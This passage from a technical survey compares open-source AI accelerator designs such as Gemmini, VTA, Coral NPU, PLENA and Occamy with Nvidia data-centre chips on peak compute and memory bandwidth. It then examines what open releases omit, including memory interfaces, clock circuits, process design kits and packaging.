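VTA depends heavily on TVM, an open compiler that translates networks from several AI frameworks into code for many kinds of hardware. Apache TVM's *VTA* describes the accelerator, its drivers and the compiler as one system. TVM divides each network into blocks that fit VTA's buffers and sends unsupported operations to the host, the ordinary processor that controls the accelerator.

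This dependence on TVM has become a problem because TVM's developers have replaced Relay, the internal program format they wrote VTA's support for. A builder would probably have to stay on an old release of TVM or rewrite that support. VTA's own repository, under the Apache 2.0 licence, last changed in April 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms's record from a year later. VTA is still useful as a simple test case. *Contour* (August 2026), a study of AI agents that write low-level programs for accelerators, used it alongside Gemmini and the newer PLENA.

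### Gemmini

Berkeley's Gemmini is a generator, like Rocket and BOOM, and uses the same BSD licence. The user sets the array size, number format, amount of on-chip memory and optional circuits, and Gemmini produces the RTL and a file that lists the hardware's options for the software. It can also produce a complete system-on-chip with Rocket or BOOM as the host.

Gemmini supports two dataflows, or ways of moving numbers through the array. In the output-stationary dataflow, each running total stays in its unit, as in the 4 by 4 example. In the weight-stationary dataflow, the array loads a block of weights, one per unit, and keeps them there while inputs and partial sums move past. This reduces memory traffic when many inputs use the same weights, as they do in a large batch.

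The generator can also imitate NVDLA's arrangement by connecting the units into adder trees. *Gemmini* (Genc, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compares a TPU-like array with an NVDLA-like array, each with 256 MAC units. The TPU-like array could run at 2.7 times the clock speed, but it took up 1.8 times the area and used 3.0 times the power. It could therefore do about 1.5 times as much work per unit of area. A builder with a tight power budget might still prefer the NVDLA-like array.

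Genc and colleagues also made a layout for an Intel 22-nanometre process, with a 16 by 16 array and Rocket as the host. It covers about 1 square millimetre. On-chip memory takes up 67% of that area and the array only 11%, so adding MAC units takes little area compared with adding the memory to supply them.

The best-known claims about Gemmini are its speed-ups, which mean little without the name of the processor used as the baseline.

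| Network | Speed-up over Rocket | Speed-up over BOOM | Images per second at 1 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (images) | 2,670 | 1,130 | 22.8 |
| SqueezeNet (images) | 1,760 | | |
| MobileNetV2 (images) | 127 | | 18.7 |
| AlexNet (images) | | | 79.3 |
| BERT (text) | 144 | | |

A speed-up of 2,670 means Rocket alone needed almost two minutes per image. ResNet50 takes about 4 billion MACs per image, so if Rocket also ran at 1 GHz, it spent nearly 30 cycles on each MAC. A simple core with well-written software should need far fewer, so the baseline program was probably not optimised. A core with vector instructions would narrow the gap further. The rate of 22.8 images per second is more informative, because it means the array did a little over a third of the work it could do at full use.

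Gemmini's speed-ups come from FireSim, the FPGA-based simulator, although the paper's summary mentions them in the same sentence as its fabricated chips. Those chips were made in TSMC's 16-nanometre process and Intel's 22-nanometre one. They show that a Gemmini design can be manufactured in a modern process, but they don't confirm the figures in the table.

The host can matter as much as the accelerator. An array like Gemmini's can perform a convolution only after the image has been rearranged into a matrix. When the host did this rearranging, replacing Rocket with BOOM doubled the speed of the image networks. After Genc and colleagues added a circuit to the accelerator to do it instead, the choice of host mattered far less.

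Gemmini's testing also supports the earlier advice to run the intended software for a long time before tape-out. When Genc and colleagues ran Linux on the complete system, the system could freeze if Linux switched programs at certain moments. They also found that Gemmini was reading parts of memory without permission. Tests without an operating system had not exposed either bug.

### Running a language model on the older designs

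Language models use three kinds of operation that image networks from before 2018 hardly needed. Attention compares the current token with every earlier one by multiplying two matrices that the model has only just computed. Softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to one:

weight(i) = exp(score i) ÷ [exp(score 1) + exp(score 2) + … ]

Normalisation rescales each layer's numbers by their average size, which takes a square root and a division. MAC units alone can't calculate exponentials, square roots or divisions, so the accelerator needs extra circuits or has to send the data to its host and wait for the result.

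Memory is the other difficulty. A model with 7 billion 8-bit weights occupies 7 gigabytes, thousands of times more than any of these designs can hold on the chip. The accelerator has to read all the weights again for every batch of new tokens. It also has to store a KV cache, which holds intermediate results for every earlier token. For a single user running Llama 3 70B on a text of 128,000 tokens, the cache takes about 39 gigabytes, according to *Combating the Memory Walls* by Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2025).

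| | NVDLA (full version) | VTA | Gemmini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 8- and 16-bit integer, 16-bit floating-point | 8-bit integer | Integer or floating-point, chosen by the user |
| Softmax and normalisation | On the host | On the host | On the host, or in optional circuits |
| On-chip memory | 512 KB buffer | 256 KB for weights, less for other data | 256 KB plus 64 KB for totals, in the 22 nm layout |
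| Compiler | Nvidia's, for image networks | Older versions of TVM | Reads ONNX, a common file format for networks; also C functions |

NVDLA is the worst fit. Its normalisation circuit implements a method that image networks used around 2012 and that today's language models don't use. Its compiler is designed for multiplications in which one side is fixed weights that it can arrange in advance, but attention multiplies two matrices that change with every text. An engineer could probably work around both problems, but the host would have to do much of the computation.

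VTA has similar gaps and supports fewer number formats. Its compiler is more general because TVM can send any operation VTA lacks to the host, so a small model might run correctly but slowly.

Gemmini has the best claim of the three to running language models. Genc and colleagues used it to run BERT, a language model from 2018, 144 times as fast as the Rocket core alone. BERT reads a whole passage at once and doesn't write text, so the array works on matrices with many rows and avoids the problem of handling one token at a time. Even so, BERT's speed-up was a small fraction of ResNet50's. Berkeley has since added optional integer circuits for softmax and normalisation to Gemmini.

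By a rough calculation, the 16 by 16 version running at 1 GHz could generate about 2.3 tokens per second for a single user with a current 7-billion-parameter model. Each token takes about one MAC per parameter, or 7 billion MACs. With one user, the array completes only 16 MACs per cycle in either dataflow, because it either uses one row at a time or spends 16 cycles loading each block of weights. It would need to read 16 gigabytes of weights per second, which one channel of ordinary computer memory can supply. The system would be slow but usable for conversation, provided that someone wrote the software and nothing else slowed it down. A larger array would be faster, but memory would then limit its speed.

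This comparison covers only inference. Training also needs wider number formats, far more memory and a way to pass gradients backwards through the network. Gemmini can generate floating-point units suitable for training, but none of the three projects offers a complete system for training language models.

### Google's Coral NPU

Coral NPU is an accelerator for earbuds, watches and smart glasses. Google first released it in 2023 as part of the Open Se Cura research project, and *Coral NPU* (Rutledge, 2025) announced it as a separate platform in October 2025. Google licenses it under Apache 2.0, according to the company's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

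Google's Coral NPU combines a small 32-bit RISC-V core with a vector unit and a matrix unit. It can therefore run a whole network by itself, including softmax and normalisation, which the vector unit handles. The *Coral NPU datasheet* lists 8- and 16-bit integer formats and 16- and 32-bit floating-point formats, but only 32 kilobytes of fast data memory.

The matrix unit, which would do most of the arithmetic, was missing from the open release until recently. Antmicro, which works with Google on the project, described it as still "underway" in July 2026 in *Renode and Verilator for Coral NPU* (2026). Google's *Platform roadmap* schedules its release for the fourth quarter of 2026, along with a compiler that accepts models from PyTorch and JAX, two widely used AI frameworks. Google published documentation for the matrix unit and the compiler on 20 October. A builder should still check that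 the repository contains the matrix unit's RTL.

The October roadmap lists the version with the matrix unit at 256 MACs per cycle and 800 MHz, or about 410 billion operations per second. The previous version performed 16 MACs per cycle. Google revised the new version's clock speed, performance and area in November, so the October figures may be out of date.

Google's overview gives slightly different targets of 512 billion operations per second and about 6 milliwatts. That works out to 85 trillion operations per second per watt, more than ten times the peak that SiFive reported for NVDLA. The 6 milliwatts is therefore probably the average power draw of an accelerator that spends most of its time waiting for a sound or a movement.

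Coral NPU's first production implementation is in a commercial chip, Synaptics' SL2619, according to Peddie's *Google Coral NPU used by Synaptics*. At Google's developer conference in May, a small board with this chip and 2 gigabytes of memory ran Gemma 3 270M, a language model with 270 million parameters, without an internet connection, according to The Decoder's *Google launches a tiny board that runs Gemma 3 locally*.

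The board is weaker evidence for the open design than it seems. Its chip performs 1 trillion operations per second, about 40 times as many as the open release of that time could, so most of its computing power must have come from circuits missing from that release, whether an early matrix unit or Synaptics' own work. The model is also so small that, by the same rough calculation as for Gemmini, even the open version with 16 MACs per cycle could in theory produce over 40 tokens per second. Google aims the design at models under 1 gigabyte, so this example shows that an open accelerator can run a current language model, but only a very small one.

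Outsiders can check Coral NPU's design more easily than most. Its tests use UVM, the industry's standard method for building test environments. UVM tests usually require an expensive commercial simulator, but Antmicro has made these run on Verilator, a free RTL simulator.

### Ara and Vortex

Ara and Vortex are programmable processors with many arithmetic units. Neither specialises in matrices, so both are slower at matrix multiplication than a systolic array of the same size, but they can run softmax, normalisation or whatever new operation the next generation of models uses.

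Ara is a vector unit from ETH Zurich that works alongside CVA6. It divides long rows of numbers among parallel lanes, usually 2 to 16. Each lane can do one 64-bit floating-point MAC per cycle or four 16-bit ones, so a 16-lane Ara does 64 16-bit MACs per cycle, a quarter as many as Gemmini's 16 by 16 array. Ara follows the standard RISC-V vector instructions, so ordinary compilers can produce code for it, and it depends less on specially written software than the other open accelerators here.

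Ara belongs to the PULP family of open designs, which uses the Solderpad licence. In *End-to-end Open Source Platforms in the era of Domain-Specific Design Automation*, Benini counts more than 60 chips made from PULP hardware. Most of those don't contain Ara, but at least one does: Yun, a 65-nanometre research chip with four lanes.

Vortex, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, is a graphics-style processor released under the Apache 2.0 licence. It extends the RISC-V instruction set so that a group of threads can run the same instruction on different data, as they do on an Nvidia GPU. Programmers can write for it in OpenCL, an open standard for parallel programs. Its developers ran 32 cores on a large FPGA at 200 MHz, with a peak of 25.6 billion floating-point operations per second.

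That speed is about a twentieth of what Gemmini's 16 by 16 array could reach at 1 GHz with 8-bit integers, though a purpose-made chip would run Vortex at a clock speed several times higher. Most AI software for GPUs uses CUDA, Nvidia's closed programming system, so someone would also have to adapt that software for Vortex. Vortex is still the closest open counterpart to the GPUs that most AI developers use, and researchers can use it to test new features that they could not add to Nvidia's own chips.

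### PLENA

PLENA, from Cambridge, Imperial College London and Edinburgh, is the only design here built specifically for large language models. Wu and colleagues presented it at ISCA 2026, a leading computer architecture conference.

PLENA's main idea is to make the array flat instead of square. A 64 by 64 array and an 8 by 512 array both have 4,096 MAC units. If memory limits the batch to 8 users, the square array has inputs for only 8 of its 64 rows and uses an eighth of its units. The flat array has only 8 rows, so the same batch uses all of them. The 512 units along each row split up the long sums, and adders combine their partial results.

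PLENA also has vector and scalar units, so it doesn't have to send softmax or normalisation to a host. Its 47 instructions can express FlashAttention, which calculates attention in small blocks so that the large table of scores never has to leave the chip. The design can store weights, intermediate values and the KV cache at 4 bits per value, which cuts the cache to a quarter of its 16-bit size and leaves room for more users.

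Storing numbers in 4 bits reduces accuracy somewhat. When Wu and colleagues tested the language model Qwen3-32B, its score fell from 89.6 to 84.1 on a programming test and from 27 to 24 on a web-search test, but did not change on school mathematics.

Wu and colleagues' main result is that PLENA produces up to 2.23 times as many tokens per second as Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020. They compared 16 simulated PLENA devices with four real A100s so that both sides had roughly the same number of multipliers. The table shows speeds relative to the A100s on a task with 90,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens.

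| Model | Four H100s | PLENA, largest batch that fits | PLENA, same batch as the A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.48 | 1.45 | 1.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.04 | 2.21 | 1.34 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.90 | 1.93 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.21 | 1.23 | 1.14 |

Much of PLENA's advantage comes from its larger batches. It served 16 users at once with the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with four for the A100s. With equal batches, its lead shrinks to between 0% and 34%. Four H100s, Nvidia's GPUs from 2022, beat PLENA on three of the four models even when PLENA used its largest batch.

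Larger batches also make each user wait longer for the first word. With the 70-billion-parameter model, PLENA took 43 seconds to produce it, compared with 30 for the A100s and 10 for the H100s. With a batch of four, PLENA took 22 seconds.

Number formats explain only part of PLENA's lead. The ordinary A100 results use 16-bit numbers, but Wu and colleagues also ran the A100s with an existing 4-bit method. This made them only 13% faster on this task with the 70-billion-parameter model, and PLENA was still almost twice as fast as the 4-bit A100s. Hardware that handles 4-bit numbers directly therefore seems to have an advantage over an older GPU that relies on software to use them.

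The two versions of the paper differ on how much memory capacity and bandwidth the simulated PLENA system has. In the 2025 version, the totals match those of a group of 16 Google TPUs, while in the conference version they match those of the A100 system. By the paper's figures, the TPU group can move about 25 terabytes per second and the four A100s about 8, yet the speed results are identical in both versions. The conference version may only correct a mistake in the description. But reading memory is the main limit on this kind of work, so if PLENA did have three times the A100s' bandwidth, the comparison would be weak evidence about the design itself.

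Nobody has made a PLENA chip. The team synthesised the RTL at 1 GHz with a predictive 7-nanometre design kit, whose invented but realistic rules let researchers estimate area and power without a factory's confidential data. No factory can manufacture from such a kit. The simulator used for the conference results differs from the RTL by about 11% on speed and 24% on power. Those differences are small compared with the claimed fourfold gain in energy efficiency, but large compared with the 17% speed advantage on Llama 3.1 8B.

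PLENA's software is also narrower than Coral NPU's or Ara's. The compiler reads a model's settings and fills in templates for attention and the other standard parts. This works for the models in the table, but a model with a new kind of layer would need a new template.

Wu and colleagues' conference paper gives the address of a public repository for the whole system, and *Contour* also describes PLENA as open source. The project page lists the RTL, compiler and simulator but names no licence. A builder needs to find a licence in the repository before using the design, because publishing code does not by itself give others permission to manufacture from it.

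## Measuring an open accelerator against a data-centre AI chip

Two short calculations, one based on the number of MAC units and the other on memory speed, give a first estimate of how far an open accelerator is behind the chips in AI data centres. The two estimates differ widely because answering one person's question needs much less arithmetic per byte of memory traffic than training a model does.

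### Peak rate

The peak rate is the number of operations an accelerator would do each second if every MAC unit were busy on every cycle, with each MAC counted as two operations:

peak rate = MAC units × 2 × clock frequency

A 16 by 16 Gemmini array has 256 units, so at 1 GHz it peaks at 0.51 trillion operations per second. The full NVDLA, with 2,048 8-bit units, peaks at 4.1 trillion at the same clock.

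A fair comparison uses the same number format on both sides, because data-centre chips have a different rate for each format. The table uses two Nvidia chips, the B200 and its successor Rubin, which Nvidia says is in full production. The rates come from Nvidia's specifications.

| Chip and format | Trillion operations per second | Multiple of Gemmini | Multiple of NVDLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, 8-bit integer | 4,500 | 8,800 | 1,100 |
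| Rubin, 8-bit integer | 250 | 490 | 61 |
| Rubin, 8-bit floating-point | 17,500 | 34,000 | 4,300 |

On 8-bit integers, the format both open designs support, Rubin is only 490 times as fast as Gemmini. This understates the gap, because Nvidia gave Rubin an eighteenth of the B200's 8-bit integer rate. Its customers have presumably moved to 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats. A 256-unit Gemmini with floating-point units would have the same peak as the integer version if it still reached 1 GHz, so 34,000 times is the better estimate for the work people buy Rubin to do.

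Specification sheets can also mislead. Nvidia lists 72,000 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second for a board of eight B200s, or 9,000 trillion per chip, but says in a footnote that this is the "sparse" rate, which applies only to models prepared so that the chip can skip half of the multiplications. The ordinary, or dense, rate is half as high.

Much of the gap comes from size. Gemmini's layout covers about 1 square millimetre. *Occamy* (Scheffler, Benz and colleagues, 2025) lists Nvidia's older H100 at 814 square millimetres and 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Eight hundred copies of the Gemmini layout, made in an older 22-nanometre process, would fit in that area and have a combined peak of 410 trillion, about a fifth of the H100's. A builder could therefore raise the peak rate greatly by repeating a published block. Supplying 800 copies with data is much harder, and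 the peak rate doesn't measure that.

### The memory ceiling

Because a chip answering one user has to reread the model's weights for every token, its memory sets a ceiling on its speed, however many MAC units it has:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

Running a model with 7 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, requires reading 7 gigabytes from memory per token. Ordinary computer memory sits on separate modules, and one DDR5-6400 channel supplies 51 gigabytes per second. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked inside the processor's package, which has room for far more wires.

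| Memory | Gigabytes per second | Ceiling, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| One channel of DDR5 | 51 | 7 |
| Two stacks of HBM2E, as in the open Occamy chip | 819 | 117 |
| Rubin's HBM4 | 22,000 | 3,100 |

The Rubin figure comes from Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet. A newer Nvidia page gives 19,200 gigabytes per second, which would lower the ceiling to about 2,700.

At 3,100 tokens per second, Rubin would be doing about 44 trillion operations per second, or 0.25% of its 8-bit floating-point peak, so its MAC units would be almost entirely idle. An open chip with one DDR5 channel and enough MAC units to keep up with that memory would be about 430 times slower than Rubin for one user, whereas comparing peak rates would make it look thousands of times slower. The 16 by 16 Gemmini array would be slower still, at the roughly 2.3 tokens per second estimated earlier. Either the MAC units or the memory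 will limit a chip's speed, so a builder who adds MAC units without faster memory soon gains nothing.

Peak rate matters again when a chip serves many users in a batch, because the chip then reads the weights once for all of them. Rubin can do about 800 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and each user needs two operations per byte, so arithmetic becomes its limit at around 400 users. For a chip with NVDLA's peak rate and one DDR5 channel, that happens at about 40 users. The KV cache adds reading for each user, so these figures are approximate. Training processes huge numbers of tokens at once, so there too the gap between the chips is closer to the ratio of their peak rates.

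Tom's Hardware notes that leading language models have moved from dense designs, which use every parameter for each token, to mixtures of experts, which use only some of them. This raises the ceiling for one user, because the formula includes only the weights the chip reads, but the memory still has to hold the whole model.

### A measured decoder

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AIChipBench*, a November benchmark of AI agents that write RTL, measured a complete language-model accelerator on an FPGA. Their reference design runs Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with about 0.8 billion parameters, at 126 MHz and takes 31.5 million cycles per token:

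126 million ÷ 31.5 million = 4 tokens per second

Each token needs about 0.8 billion MACs, so the design completes roughly 25 MACs per cycle. It draws about 9 watts, including its memory, and uses 2.25 joules per token.

The memory interface delivers at most 64 bytes per cycle, or 8 gigabytes per second. If each weight takes one byte, this bandwidth limits the design to 10 tokens per second, and it reaches only 40% of that. In Wang and colleagues' model of the design, computing takes 65% of the cycles, waiting for memory takes 28% and control takes 7%. Doubling the memory bandwidth would raise the speed by only 14%. Even if the design never waited for memory, it would produce about 5.6 tokens per second.

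The main limit is therefore the compute engine. Every layer of the model uses the same engine in turn, and the whole accelerator contains 224 of the FPGA's multiplier blocks. This keeps the circuit small but makes larger models proportionally slower. The reference design for Qwen3.5-4B, a model five times the size, has a similarly sized engine and produces 0.8 tokens per second.

| Model | Tokens per second | Power, watts |
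|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.1 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.8 | 10.1 |

People read at perhaps five tokens per second, so only the smallest of these models comes close to a comfortable speed. A purpose-made chip could run the same RTL at a higher clock. At 1 GHz, the smallest model would produce about 32 tokens per second if the memory kept pace. That would require about 25 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, which one DDR5 channel could supply. The estimate is optimistic, because memory delays take more cycles at a higher clock.

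### Occamy, an open chip with high-bandwidth memory

Occamy, from ETH Zurich and the University of Bologna, is the best evidence that open designs can go well beyond this scale. Scheffler and colleagues call it the first open-source RISC-V chip shown in silicon with many cores spread over several chiplets, which are small chips made to share a package. Its two chiplets are made in GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometre process and cover 73 square millimetres each. Each has its own stack of HBM, for a total of 32 gibibytes.

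Occamy has 432 small cores in 48 clusters. In each cluster, eight cores calculate while a ninth copies the next block of data into the cluster's local memory. The arithmetic cores have streaming units, which feed numbers from that memory directly into the floating-point unit. A simple loop that multiplies and adds two lists of numbers normally takes eight instructions per element, only one of which does arithmetic, and the streaming units reduce the loop to that one instruction. On large 64-bit matrix multiplications, they made the chip 2.7 times as fast, and it reached 89% of its peak rate.

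Each of Occamy's 384 arithmetic cores can do eight 8-bit floating-point MACs per cycle. Counting each MAC as two operations, the peak at 1 GHz is 384 × 8 × 2 billion, or 6.1 trillion operations per second. Scheffler and colleagues measured 4.1 trillion on the finished chip. Rubin's peak is about 2,850 times Occamy's, but its memory is only 27 times as fast, so for a single user Occamy is much closer to a data-centre chip than it is in peak arithmetic.

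Occamy beat Nvidia's A100 on one kind of work, in which one matrix is almost all zeros, as is common in scientific computing. It did 307 billion useful 64-bit operations per second, compared with 286 billion in the best published A100 result that Scheffler and colleagues found. The A100 figure comes from a separate study, so the two chips may not have run the same matrices. Language models mostly use dense matrices, where the A100 is far ahead.

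Occamy's language-model result needs more caution because the reported figures are inconsistent. Scheffler and colleagues report up to 490 tokens per second on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using 16-bit numbers and 75% of the chip's peak rate. At two operations per parameter per token, that speed would take about 5.9 trillion operations per second, nearly twice Occamy's 16-bit peak of 3.1 trillion. At 75% of that peak, the chip should produce about 190 tokens per second. The paper may count tokens differently.

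In that test Occamy also processed a whole text at once rather than generating one token by token, which is much slower for a single user. With 16-bit weights, GPT-J takes up 12 gigabytes, so Occamy's memory bandwidth would limit it to about 68 tokens per second. That would still be a useful speed, but Scheffler and colleagues did not measure how fast Occamy generates text.

ETH Zurich's team built Occamy as a research prototype, according to *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026), and no company sells it. The RTL for its cores and internal connections is open, but the HBM controllers came from Rambus, a commercial supplier. A much larger version would also need a redesign, because Occamy connects its clusters through crossbars, switches that join every input to every output, and these grow quickly as clusters are added. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets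 for HPC and AI* (2025), a review of Occamy and its planned successors, describes the crossbars as an obstacle to scaling.

### Many small chips in place of a large one

If one open chip is too slow, a builder could connect hundreds. Data centres already combine chips this way. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes a rack in which 72 Rubin GPUs behave as a single accelerator. Whether this would work with small open chips depends on how the builder divides the model among them and how much data they have to exchange.

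The simplest way to divide a model among chips is to give each chip a few of its layers. Each chip passes on only one short list of numbers per token, about 8 kilobytes for a typical 7-billion-parameter model, so a slow link is enough. This lets a group of chips hold a model too large for any one of them. It doesn't make a single user's answer faster, because the chips work one after another, but requests from several users can keep them all busy at once.

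Another way is to give every chip a slice of every layer. All the chips then read their weights at the same time, so their bandwidth adds up. However, they have to combine their results about twice per layer, or 64 times per token in a model with 32 layers. Suppose each exchange takes 10 microseconds. With ten chips, each with one DDR5 channel, reading the 7 gigabytes takes 13.7 milliseconds and the exchanges add 0.6 milliseconds, so the group produces about 70 tokens per second. Matching Rubin's bandwidth would take 430 such chips. They could read the weights in 0.3 milliseconds, but the exchanges would still take at least 0.6 milliseconds, limiting the group to a third of Rubin's ceiling.

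Small chips can therefore stand in for a large one when few people use the model and nobody needs the highest speed. Kimi K2.5, for example, has a trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. At one byte per parameter, it would fit in the memory of about 30 Occamy systems. If each system held some of the layers, together they could generate up to 25 tokens per second for one user, and passing results between systems would add only a few milliseconds per token. Nobody has built such a machine, and its software would be a large project. Still, by this estimate, open designs are much closer to running a very large model slowly for private use than their peak rates imply.

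When many users are served at once, arithmetic speed becomes the limit. Matching the peak 8-bit speed of one Rubin would take about 2,850 Occamy systems, with 5,700 stacks of HBM compared with Rubin's eight. At the power Scheffler and colleagues measured, the Occamy chiplets alone would draw about 44 kilowatts. Nvidia assumes 1.8 kilowatts per Rubin in some of its performance projections, so the Occamy systems would use roughly 25 times as much power, before counting their memory. Most of this disadvantage comes from Occamy's older manufacturing process and general-purpose cores, and publishing more RTL would not remove it.

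Training a model across several chips also requires fast links between them. In the usual method, each chip works through different examples, and then the chips share their corrections to the weights. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 16-bit corrections, each chip sends about 28 gigabytes per step. Rubin's links could move that in under 20 milliseconds. Occamy's only fast link joins the two chiplets in one package. Its link to other hardware carries 1.33 gigabits per second, so the same exchange would take almost three minutes. Some training methods share corrections only once every few hundred steps, which would reduce the delay. A builder could also add a better link, but fast links are among the harder parts of a chip to obtain.

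Better links would not reduce the number of chips needed. About 1,650 Rubins, sustaining 40% of their 8-bit peak, would take 100 days to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110. Finishing in the same time would take 2.8 million Occamy systems, each running at its measured 4.1 trillion operations per second. Their chiplets would draw 44 megawatts, which a large data centre could supply, but the systems would also need 5.6 million stacks of HBM. An organisation able to buy that much HBM would do better to design a larger chip.

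### Uses within reach

Open designs can already handle image recognition, speech commands and similar jobs on small devices, where NVDLA and Coral NPU have been built into products. They can also run language models of up to about a billion parameters for one user, at around reading speed on an FPGA and faster on a purpose-made chip.

With a purpose-made chip and ordinary memory, a 7-billion-parameter model could generate up to 7 tokens per second per memory channel for one user. With HBM, it could exceed 100 tokens per second. A well-funded team could realistically reach these speeds, or run a trillion-parameter model slowly on a few dozen linked systems, but no open chip has demonstrated either. Someone willing to write the software and accept long training times could also train or adapt small models on hardware like Occamy.

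Today's open designs can't train a frontier model or serve large models to thousands of people at a competitive cost. A builder could start from open RTL and reach that level, but would also need a modern manufacturing process, large supplies of HBM, fast links between chips and the engineers to put them all together.

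## Finding what a published design leaves out

Most open releases cover a chip's logic well but cover the rest of what a builder needs unevenly, and few projects list what is missing. An analyst can find the gaps by listing what a chip needs to boot an operating system, then checking the files for each item. The core needs memory to hold its program and a circuit that exchanges data with that memory. It also needs a clock signal, connections to the outside, and interrupts, which tell it that a device or timer needs attention. Somebody has to turn all of this into a layout for a particular factory, then test the chips and write the software.

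### Moving the C910 into an open system

Alibaba published the C910, a production core, with a small system around it. Fu and colleagues had to get the core running inside Cheshire, ETH Zurich's open system-on-chip, before they could compare it with CVA6. Many of the C910's signals had fixed values that suited only Alibaba's own system, and its interrupts, debugging and memory connections all needed work.

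Linux relies on a timer interrupt to switch between programs, and on device interrupts to detect events such as the arrival of a network packet. The C910 came with its own interrupt controllers, which departed from the RISC-V standard. Fu and colleagues replaced them with Cheshire's.

Adding debug support took more effort. RISC-V has a standard way to halt a core from outside and inspect its registers, but the C910 did not follow it. Fu and colleagues added the missing control registers, a signal that requests a halt, and a new exception that makes the core respond. On a halt, the core now discards the instructions in progress, records where it stopped, and fetches its next instruction from the debug module. The request also has to wake a sleeping core. These changes alter the internals of an out-of-order pipeline, so whoever makes them has to understand how the core works as well as how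 to connect it.

Cheshire has its own second-level cache, so Fu and colleagues removed the C910's. They then had to adapt the first-level caches, which used Alibaba's variant of an Arm bus protocol. The variant includes a request that transfers a block of data from the highest address downwards. The standard protocol has no such request, so they converted it into an ordinary upward one.

After these changes, the C910 booted Linux on an FPGA board using Cheshire's existing software. Fu and colleagues also linked to a public repository for their version, which should spare the next builder most of this work. A builder could not have learned from the core's licence or benchmark scores that the work was necessary.

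A design that boots on an FPGA can still lack other parts that a custom chip needs. An FPGA already contains memory blocks, clock circuits and fast input/output, and its board has memory chips attached. For their custom-chip layouts, Fu and colleagues took the gates and memory blocks from libraries for GlobalFoundries' process. A chip for sale would also need a real memory interface, a clock source and a package.

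### Parts that RTL does not supply

A fast memory interface is probably the hardest part to find in an open release. It has a digital half, the controller, which schedules reads and writes, and an analogue half, the PHY, which drives the wires. Engineers can write the controller in RTL, but the PHY needs finer timing than RTL can describe. On a DDR5-6400 channel, each data wire carries 6.4 billion bits per second, so one bit lasts 156 picoseconds. RTL works in whole clock cycles, and at 1 GHz one cycle lasts as long as about six of those bits. The PHY has to sample each bit near its middle and correct for small differences between wires and for changes in temperature. Specialists design much of it transistor by transistor for one manufacturing process, so moving to another process means redoing much of the work.

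*Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* suggests that these interfaces may be the biggest obstacle to making chips more open. In Occamy, the HBM interface fills a quarter of each chiplet, and Rambus supplied both the controller and the PHY.

Open projects often avoid the problem by using slower memory. *Cheshire* (Ottaviano, Benz and colleagues, 2023) describes a fully digital interface for a type of memory that needs only 22 fast signal wires. An adjustable delay shifts the clock by a quarter of a cycle, so each clock edge falls in the middle of a bit. The interface moves up to 750 megabytes per second at 200 MHz, although the memory's standard allows 933 MHz. One DDR5 channel is 68 times as fast. Even if a builder could attach enough memory to hold 7 gigabytes of weights, a chip with this interface would need more than nine seconds to read them for one token.

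Fast links to other chips raise the same difficulty. Each lane of a serial link sends bits one after another down a pair of wires, and the receiver has to work out from the signal itself where each bit begins. EPAC, a RISC-V test chip from the European Processor Initiative, has a serial link with eight lanes of up to 25 gigabits per second each. The German company EXTOLL designed the link, according to *EPAC* (Mantovani, Banchelli and colleagues, 2026). The chip has no memory controller, so it reaches main memory through this link and an FPGA on a separate board.

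Designers can also build a link entirely from digital logic if they use many slow wires over a short distance. Occamy's two chiplets exchange data this way at 64 gigabits per second, but the link takes up 11% of each chiplet and works because the chiplets sit side by side in one package.

Clock circuits are small and easy to overlook. A board normally supplies a slow, steady reference signal, and an oscillator on the chip multiplies it. Neo, the 65-nanometre test chip for Cheshire, receives a 32 kHz signal from its board and runs at up to 325 MHz, about 10,000 times as fast. The oscillator's speed depends on the transistors, the voltage and the temperature, so its design is specific to one manufacturing process. Cheshire's RTL omits the clock generator but includes a port for controlling it.

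The RTL for a cache declares its memory as a large array but leaves out the physical memory blocks needed to make it. If a synthesis tool built that array from ordinary gates, it would take up several times the necessary area. Chip designers instead use a memory compiler, a program that generates dense memory blocks for a specific manufacturing process. EPAC contains 991 of these blocks.

The memory cells inside caches are among the hardest things for a factory to make. Rapidus, a Japanese chipmaker, has shown working transistors in its 2-nanometre process but is reportedly struggling to combine them into working memory cells (Shilov, 2026, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*). A published cache design cannot solve this manufacturing problem.

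All these parts, including the gate library, depend on the process design kit, or PDK, which holds the factory's layout rules and its models of how transistors and wires behave. GlobalFoundries, SkyWater and the German institute IHP have opened kits for 180- and 130-nanometre processes, and ICsprout recently released one at 55 nanometres. But Occamy needed a 12-nanometre process. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* points out that designers can't close this gap themselves, because only the factories can publish their kits.

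Packaging is the last physical part, and RTL contains almost nothing about it. EPAC sits upside down on its package, on solder bumps 150 micrometres apart, and a 22 by 22 grid of solder balls connects the package to the board. Engineers have to assign each signal to a bump while they draw the layout. Memory inside the package makes this harder. Occamy's chiplets and their Micron HBM stacks sit on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that carries the wires between them. GlobalFoundries made the interposer too.

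### Work that remains after the parts are in place

EPAC also shows how much work follows the RTL. It includes open designs, though it isn't itself an open release. A modified CVA6 runs one of its units, and another uses the same family of small cores as Occamy. According to Mantovani and colleagues, the partners froze the code in January 2022, sent the layout to GlobalFoundries that October, received the first chips in February 2023 and finished testing them in October 2023. The factory had the design for only about four of those 21 months.

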